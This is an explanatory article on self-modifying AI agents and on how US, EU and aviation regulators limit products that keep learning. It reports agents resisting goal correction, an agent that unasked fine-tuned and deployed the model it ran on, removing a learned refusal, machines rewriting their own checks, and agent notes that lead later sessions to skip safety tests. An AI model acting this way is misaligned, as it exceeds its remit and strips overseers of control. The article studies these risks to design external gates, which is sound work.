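| By its present goals, assuming that its present program stays in charge ("ignorant") | 6 | 6 |
| By its present goals, allowing for how the changed program will act ("realistic") | 6 | 1.5 |

A hedonistic agent uses the bug to change its goals. An ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent leaves its goals alone because it foresees that, with different goals, its future self would play badly.

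In the proof for realistic agents, a successor that would sometimes act worse by the agent's present goals scores lower than the present program, because its value includes the expected loss. The agent therefore doesn't choose that successor, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that the agent changes itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues don't need this assumption, because even an agent that settles ties arbitrarily makes only harmless changes.

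The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best action and foresees the effects of every change to itself. It covers changes to the agent but not to its surroundings, so the agent might still alter the chess program to report wins.

A realistic agent can also be hard to correct. If its designers specified the wrong goals, it will resist attempts to change them. If it is supposed to learn its goals from people, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Everitt and colleagues add that it may switch off exploration, because trying new actions usually lowers its expected score.

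### Small errors that grow

No real agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose first choice may fall short of the best by a small amount ε, measured in discounted future score. If the version that runs at step t falls short by δ, that loss counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1. The agent tolerates a loss of up to ε there, so the later loss can be as large as

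δ = ε / γ^(t−1),

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything the agent could still have earned.

For example, suppose one button scores 1 per step and a second scores 0. With γ = 0.9, the best possible total is 10. Let the tolerance ε be 0.1. The agent could install a program that presses the first button for 44 steps and the second forever after. Measured from step 1, this lowers the total by 0.9^44 × 10, or 0.097, which is within the tolerance. From step 45 on, the agent loses every point it could still have scored. An agent that can't rewrite itself, and that stays within ε of the best choice in every situation, would choose again at step 45. Pressing the second button even once would then lower its total by 1, ten times the tolerance.

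An agent that gives more weight to the future deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the same tolerance of 1% of the best total, complete loss becomes possible only at step 460.

Other kinds of error don't grow this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε per step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long the agent runs. With an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. Tětek and colleagues prove similar constant bounds for agents with inaccurate beliefs or the wrong discount factor. Such agents never install a successor that looks worse by their own slightly mistaken standards.

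The exponential result describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would perform this badly. The result assumes that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody can step in to correct it. The loss matters only to people who care more about the distant future than the agent does, since it is always small in the agent's own discounted terms. Designers could easily be in this position if they used discounting just to make planning easier.

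Recent language models show how unreliable real self-modification can be. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model access to their own weights and asked them to reduce their failures on mathematics problems. Each could run code and test its edits on practice problems. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4-billion one withdrew edits that had stopped it from solving anything. The 9-billion model ran 18 tests, then submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 27-billion model's best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it hadn't seen. The smaller models' failures were immediate and obvious, unlike the delayed losses in the theorem.

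### A machine that must prove its changes are useful

The Gödel machine would avoid such mistakes by requiring proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that contains axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goals. The program searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would be more useful than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone would allow the search to continue, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile.

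The proof requirement is strict. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove, so the machine must ignore some rewrites that would help. With limited time and memory, it must also ignore any whose proofs are too long to find. Small rewrites are often easier to prove useful. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close can justify leaving at once without working out the best route.

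Schmidhuber's design contains no unmodifiable software, so the machine can also rewrite the check that its changes must pass. It may change its proof searcher, its axioms and even its goals, provided that it first proves the change useful by its existing goals. If the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete the proof searcher. Each rewrite has to satisfy only the rules the machine has at that point, and after the first rewrite these may differ from the original ones.

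The machine can also prove that a harmful rewrite is useful if its axioms describe the environment wrongly. Rohrs and colleagues exposed the same weakness in adaptive control, where the stability proofs were valid but assumed that the plant had no unmodelled dynamics.

### An agent that replaced its own model

In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* described an agent that, without being asked, changed the model it ran on. Irregular is a company that tests the security of AI systems. Its researchers took an open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download and alter, and loaded it twice from the same file. One copy powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain.

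The application translated ordinary English into commands in an invented query language called kelp. A user might ask it to add a column containing each rating minus 1.09. At first it got none of the test queries right.

The researchers told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training, changing the weights or deploying a new model. The agent had access to the application's code, testing and training tools, the model's weights and the means to deploy a new version. It identified the model it shared with the application as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the result. This replaced the model behind the application and all future sessions of the coding agent.

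The working environment strongly affected what agents did. They were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when they had a clear way to fix the application's software. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when neither the task nor the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

Irregular also demonstrated two side effects. An updated model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. Self-modification also removed a refusal the model had learned. Each change affected every service and agent that used the shared model.

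The experiment shows that an agent told to fix a fault can end up modifying itself if it has enough access. It doesn't show that the agent was trying to escape control. The model couldn't have known an invented language, so the agent used fine-tuning, a normal and effective way to teach a model something new, which nobody had ruled out. The experiment also can't show how often this would happen in ordinary companies, because the researchers placed everything needed for the update within the agent's reach. A clear software fix makes self-modification less likely, and withholding permission to replace the model would prevent it.

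### Inside or outside the agent's reach

The heater shows why it matters who can change a limit. With a stuck thermometer, the scope limit stopped the gain at 2. Suppose the program keeps that limit in a settings file and can raise the limit whenever it blocks an update. The gain then climbs to the edge of instability, just as it would with no limit. This can happen without the program having any desire to escape, because raising the limit is just another step in trying to reduce the error.

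Some agents can change more than a settings file. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that can alter a neural network's data, objective, update rule or architecture from inside the training run. While trying to speed up learning, an agent with this much access could remove elastic weight consolidation, which is a term in the objective, or gradient projection, which is a step in the update rule.

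A separate program could still compare the finished network with a reference model and reject it if the KL divergence was too large. This works only if the agent cannot write to the reference model, the test data, the threshold or the comparison program. The F-15's engineers followed the same principle when they put the safety monitors on different processors from the learning networks.

Fan and colleagues combined both kinds of limit in the session they gave their models. The software around the model blocked automated training, network access and edits to certain layers, including the output layer. In one version, it also tested the proposed edit once on reserved problems that the model couldn't otherwise use. The model then decided whether to submit the edit, and it withdrew the edit in five of the first eight such sessions. The model couldn't control the test, but it could choose how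 to act on the result, so a model with poor judgement could have submitted an edit that did badly. An external gate would have rejected that edit automatically.

Limits that an agent applies to itself are still useful. The agent may notice a problem that no outside test covers, and it can stop before wasting time on a bad change. An external limit can be too crude or out of date. But if the agent's judgement has become worse and the two limits disagree, only the external one still holds.

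Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) likewise argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a gate offers no protection if the agent can loosen, bypass or delete it. They suggest unchangeable monitors, outside approval, hardware constraints or a sandbox in which the agent can only propose edits. They also consider letting the agent edit its gate if the gate accepts the edit. This resembles the Gödel machine and has the same weakness, because if the gate wrongly accepts one change to itself, it may be too weak to stop the next.

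### Memory can change an agent too

An agent whose weights are protected can still change its behavior by writing notes for its later sessions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) counts memory and skills among the things a self-improving system can update. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, a memory of past bug fixes made an agent refuse far fewer malicious requests.

Notes can also weaken a gate without altering it. Suppose a coding agent records that the safety test takes an hour and isn't needed for small changes. Later sessions read the note and skip the test. The test program and the weights are unchanged, but the limit no longer works. The note can't have this effect if the deployment system refuses every version that hasn't passed the test.

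That doesn't make all notes safe, because many harmful actions involve no deployment. A developer could let the agent write temporary notes freely but require approval before a note becomes a standing instruction. The approval step would slow learning from experience, and reviewers could still miss the harm in notes that look harmless, such as the customer-service agent's record of a highly rated refund.

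### Separate permissions for training and deployment

Training a model produces a new file, which affects nobody until someone uses it. Deploying a model that people have already tested is often routine. Irregular argues that the combination needs special control because it can make lasting changes that nobody separately approved.

If training and deployment required separate permissions, the coding agent could fine-tune a copy of the model but not deploy it. Somebody else could then test for effects unrelated to the repair, since the model could answer every kelp query correctly and still have retained confidential data or stopped refusing something it used to refuse. The approval should apply to a single file, identified by a cryptographic fingerprint, so that it doesn't cover a version the agent trains further after the test.

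The tester should also be independent of the new model. In Irregular's system, the updated model would power the next coding agent, so a fault in the model could affect the agent meant to find it. Wen identifies independent validation as a central constraint on self-improving systems in general.

A deployment check alone isn't enough. If the agent trains on private records, the new model file may contain them, and anyone who copies it may be able to recover them even if nobody deploys the model. Permission to train should therefore specify which data the agent may use and who may read the resulting file.

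These controls slow adaptation. Cursor's five-hour update cycle, for example, leaves little time for people to examine each version. Automated tests are fast enough, but they find only problems somebody thought to test for.

### Could an agent become insensitive to correction?

An agent might leave every limit in place and still become harder for people to correct. Wang and colleagues call the ability to keep learning from correction "teachability" and argue that tests of present behaviour can fail to detect its loss. An agent could lose the concepts it needs to understand a correction, give corrections less weight, or start rejecting changes that would restore its ability to learn.

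Suppose an agent learns from two signals, its task score and human corrections. Corrections sometimes lower the task score, so an edit that halves their weight looks like an improvement. After ten such edits, a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect. The agent may still pass every existing test, because the people testing it haven't yet tried to correct it.

The ideas in this argument have different amounts of support. Everitt and colleagues expect an ideal agent to resist correction, but they don't prove it, because their theorems cover only changes an agent makes to itself. Dohare and colleagues showed that ordinary neural networks can lose plasticity, but those networks didn't choose to lose it. Wang and colleagues also rely on their earlier capacity theorem, which doesn't show that any particular agent will stop learning.

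Their experiment adds very little. They trained two versions of a small classifier on artificial data, stopping one at a fixed training budget and continuing the other to 2.4 times that budget. Both reached about 92% accuracy. The researchers then gave each the same correction.

| Version | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy gained on new correction examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the budget | 91.7% | 0.50 ± 0.39 points |
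| Trained beyond the budget | 91.5% | 0.44 ± 0.33 points |

The gains differ by 0.06 percentage points, much less than the uncertainty in either figure. The classifier also didn't modify its own learning rule or choose to train for longer, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would make itself harder to correct. Wang and colleagues describe it as a toy illustration and don't claim that it applies to deployed systems.

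Before deploying a new version of the agent, developers could give a copy of it a standard correction and test whether it learns the general lesson from a fixed number of examples. Wang and colleagues suggest rejecting any self-edit that reduces this ability below a minimum. They also propose protecting some capacity, such as an adapter that only human corrections can change.

The source of the corrections would also need protection. A model that learns readily from a few examples can learn harmful behaviour from them, and even harmless examples can weaken its safety training. A channel that stays open for correction therefore needs limits on who may use it and how much each correction may change the model.

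## What do regulators require of products that keep learning?

Regulators usually approve a product as it is on the day they examine it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. If a device keeps learning, the version in use may soon differ from the one the FDA examined. A regulator can respond by forbidding learning after approval, or by approving limits on change together with the product.

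### A plan for future changes

A US manufacturer normally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress made an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that such a plan have three parts, and the August 2025 version recommends the same three. The guidance isn't binding, although the exception is law.

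The first part describes the permitted modifications. The FDA wants these limited to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. The plan should specify whether software or a person will install each update, and whether every device will receive the same one. It should also state how often updates are expected, which can range from less than once a year to continuously. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests setting "boundaries or guardrails".

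The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the model's developers. If an update fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and withhold the update.

The third part is an impact assessment, which compares the benefits and risks of each change and describes how the changes affect one another and what their cumulative effect is.

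The FDA also asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Comparing it with the original stops small permitted losses from adding up over successive updates.

A similar rule applies to competitors. Many makers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. A changed version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

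The guidance is less strict about repeated testing. Manufacturers are expected to explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about reused test data, but they don't have to limit the total chance of error over a product's lifetime. If a manufacturer tests enough updates, a harmful one could still pass by chance.

### When a change needs a new submission

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor for intensive-care patients. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original's. An update that meets these conditions needs no new submission. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin. The manufacturer would need a new submission to add this use, because the plan included no method for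 testing predictions.

A permitted change also needs a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In another example, the plan allows retraining of software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer has to use a different standard from the one in the protocol for judging which answers are correct. The FDA would then require a new submission even though the plan lists the change.

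Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too, so a manufacturer can't loosen its own limits the way an agent with access to its gate could. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", and therefore illegal to sell across state lines.

### An update to Fibresolve

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe how the manufacturer made this change under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. Some of them work for the manufacturer.

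The plan required the new version to be less than 10 percentage points worse than the first, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly left unflagged | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

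The new version passed easily, but it gained only three correct answers in each group, which could be due to chance. The margin was also generous, since a loss of 10 points would have meant missing about a quarter of the patients the first version identified. When a patient's lung capacity isn't available, as for 29 of the 300, the software uses the first version.

The test reused the scans, dated 2005 to 2018, that had supported the original authorisation. In its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, FDA warned that the original results might not apply to modern equipment, and it required a further study with newer scans. The test therefore shows that the second version is no worse than the first on the old scans, but it provides little evidence of how either performs on new ones.

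### Does any approved device keep learning?

Few AI-enabled devices have a change plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, examined 794 that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The number is growing, at least in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, and the FDA had cleared 22 of them in 2025.

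A device that has a plan doesn't necessarily learn by itself. The FDA is willing to consider plans for continuous learning, but FDA official Jessica Paulsen said in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device, according to Healthcare Dive. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for supervising medical AI, describes the devices on the market as generally locked. China forbids adaptive learning while a device is in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*.

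The FDA has cleared an insulin system called the iLet Bionic Pancreas and describes its algorithm as adaptive. The system needs only the user's body weight to start. Every five minutes it reads a glucose sensor and calculates a dose, and one of its three controllers "continually adapts" to the user's basic need for insulin, according to a copy of the FDA record published by Innolitics. This seems to contradict Paulsen's statement, but Paulsen was probably referring to AI models that retrain themselves. The iLet resembles the adaptive controllers used in engineering, which adjust their settings by a fixed rule.

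### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its main requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

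Under Article 43(4), changes to the performance or design of a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as a substantial modification if the provider set them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, the provider of a hiring tool might specify monthly retraining on new applications, with minimum accuracy and a maximum difference in error rates between men and women. Retraining within those limits would need no new assessment, but using the tool to decide whom to dismiss would need one because that is a different purpose.

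*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define such changes, and names the FDA's change plans as the most developed model available. Medical devices must also comply with separate EU device law, which has no explicit provision for algorithms that learn after sale, according to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*.

Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects most applicants from one district. The lender never learns that many of them would have repaid, so retraining on its own records can't correct the mistake. It could obtain the missing data by approving a small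 random sample of the rejected applicants, but it would lose money when some of them defaulted. The Act doesn't prescribe a remedy or a numerical test such as the convergence condition for performative prediction.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products under the EU's harmonised safety laws now apply from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

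### Why aviation starts with frozen models

Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design, and the manufacturer needs approval to change it. A neural network that learned in flight would depart from the approved design as soon as its weights changed. If each of 200 aircraft updated its own network once a day, the fleet would produce 73,000 versions a year. Engineers normally test the exact software an aircraft will carry, and testing that many versions would be impractical.

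The European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap from the same year distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The roadmap starts with learned AI because existing assurance methods fit it better. Neither document explains how to certify a network that retrains itself in flight.

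A frozen model can still be improved using flight data. An airline can record the data, the developer can retrain the model on the ground, and the regulator can assess the result as a design change. Some systems also adapt in flight without retraining a network. The Space Launch System's adaptive controller has flown with astronauts aboard, but it adjusts only a few gains within fixed limits, and NASA approved it under its own procedures for rockets.

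### How the three approaches limit change

| | US medical devices | EU high-risk systems | Civil aviation guidance from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | changes listed in the plan, normally within the approved use | changes fixed in the first assessment, within the intended purpose | no learning in operation |
| Rate | the manufacturer states the expected frequency | no general limit | no change between approved versions |
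| Direction | updates must maintain or improve safety or effectiveness and meet preset pass marks | the system must still meet the Act's requirements, and providers must address biased feedback | each new version must meet the safety requirements |

None of the three sets a general limit on how much a model's behaviour may change. The FDA comes closest by requiring comparison with the original, but average performance can stay the same while results for individual patients change. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues reported that Fibresolve's two versions agreed for 96.7% of patients. The FDA's guidance asks manufacturers whether they plan to tell users when an update would meaningfully change a patient's result, but it sets no minimum level of agreement between versions.

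The rules also contain no general formula for how fast a product may safely update, even though a wrong diagnosis may take months to discover. They include no measure of whether a model can still learn from corrections after many updates.

### Do frozen models grow stale?

Manufacturers object that separate submissions delay improvements. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues make this point about diagnostic software, which its makers expect to improve over time. A model can also become less accurate even if nobody alters it, because hospitals replace scanners and change how they treat patients. This decline can go unnoticed, and *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture it because gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event.

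The FDA lets manufacturers retrain and test a model periodically under an approved plan, and monitor it in use. That should be enough when conditions change over months or years, as they do when a hospital buys new scanners. However, there are few plans, which suggests that the system isn't yet easy to use or that manufacturers see little benefit in it. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. The review of radiology devices also found that the public summaries of the 34 devices with plans don't mention continuous monitoring or preset triggers for retraining. The confidential plans may contain these details, but doctors and patients can't check.

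Periodic retraining is too slow when conditions change within hours. A person's need for insulin can shift overnight, and an aircraft can lose part of its tail in a second. In such cases, regulators would have to approve the rule by which the product adapts and the limits on that adaptation, because nobody could test each new setting before the product used it.
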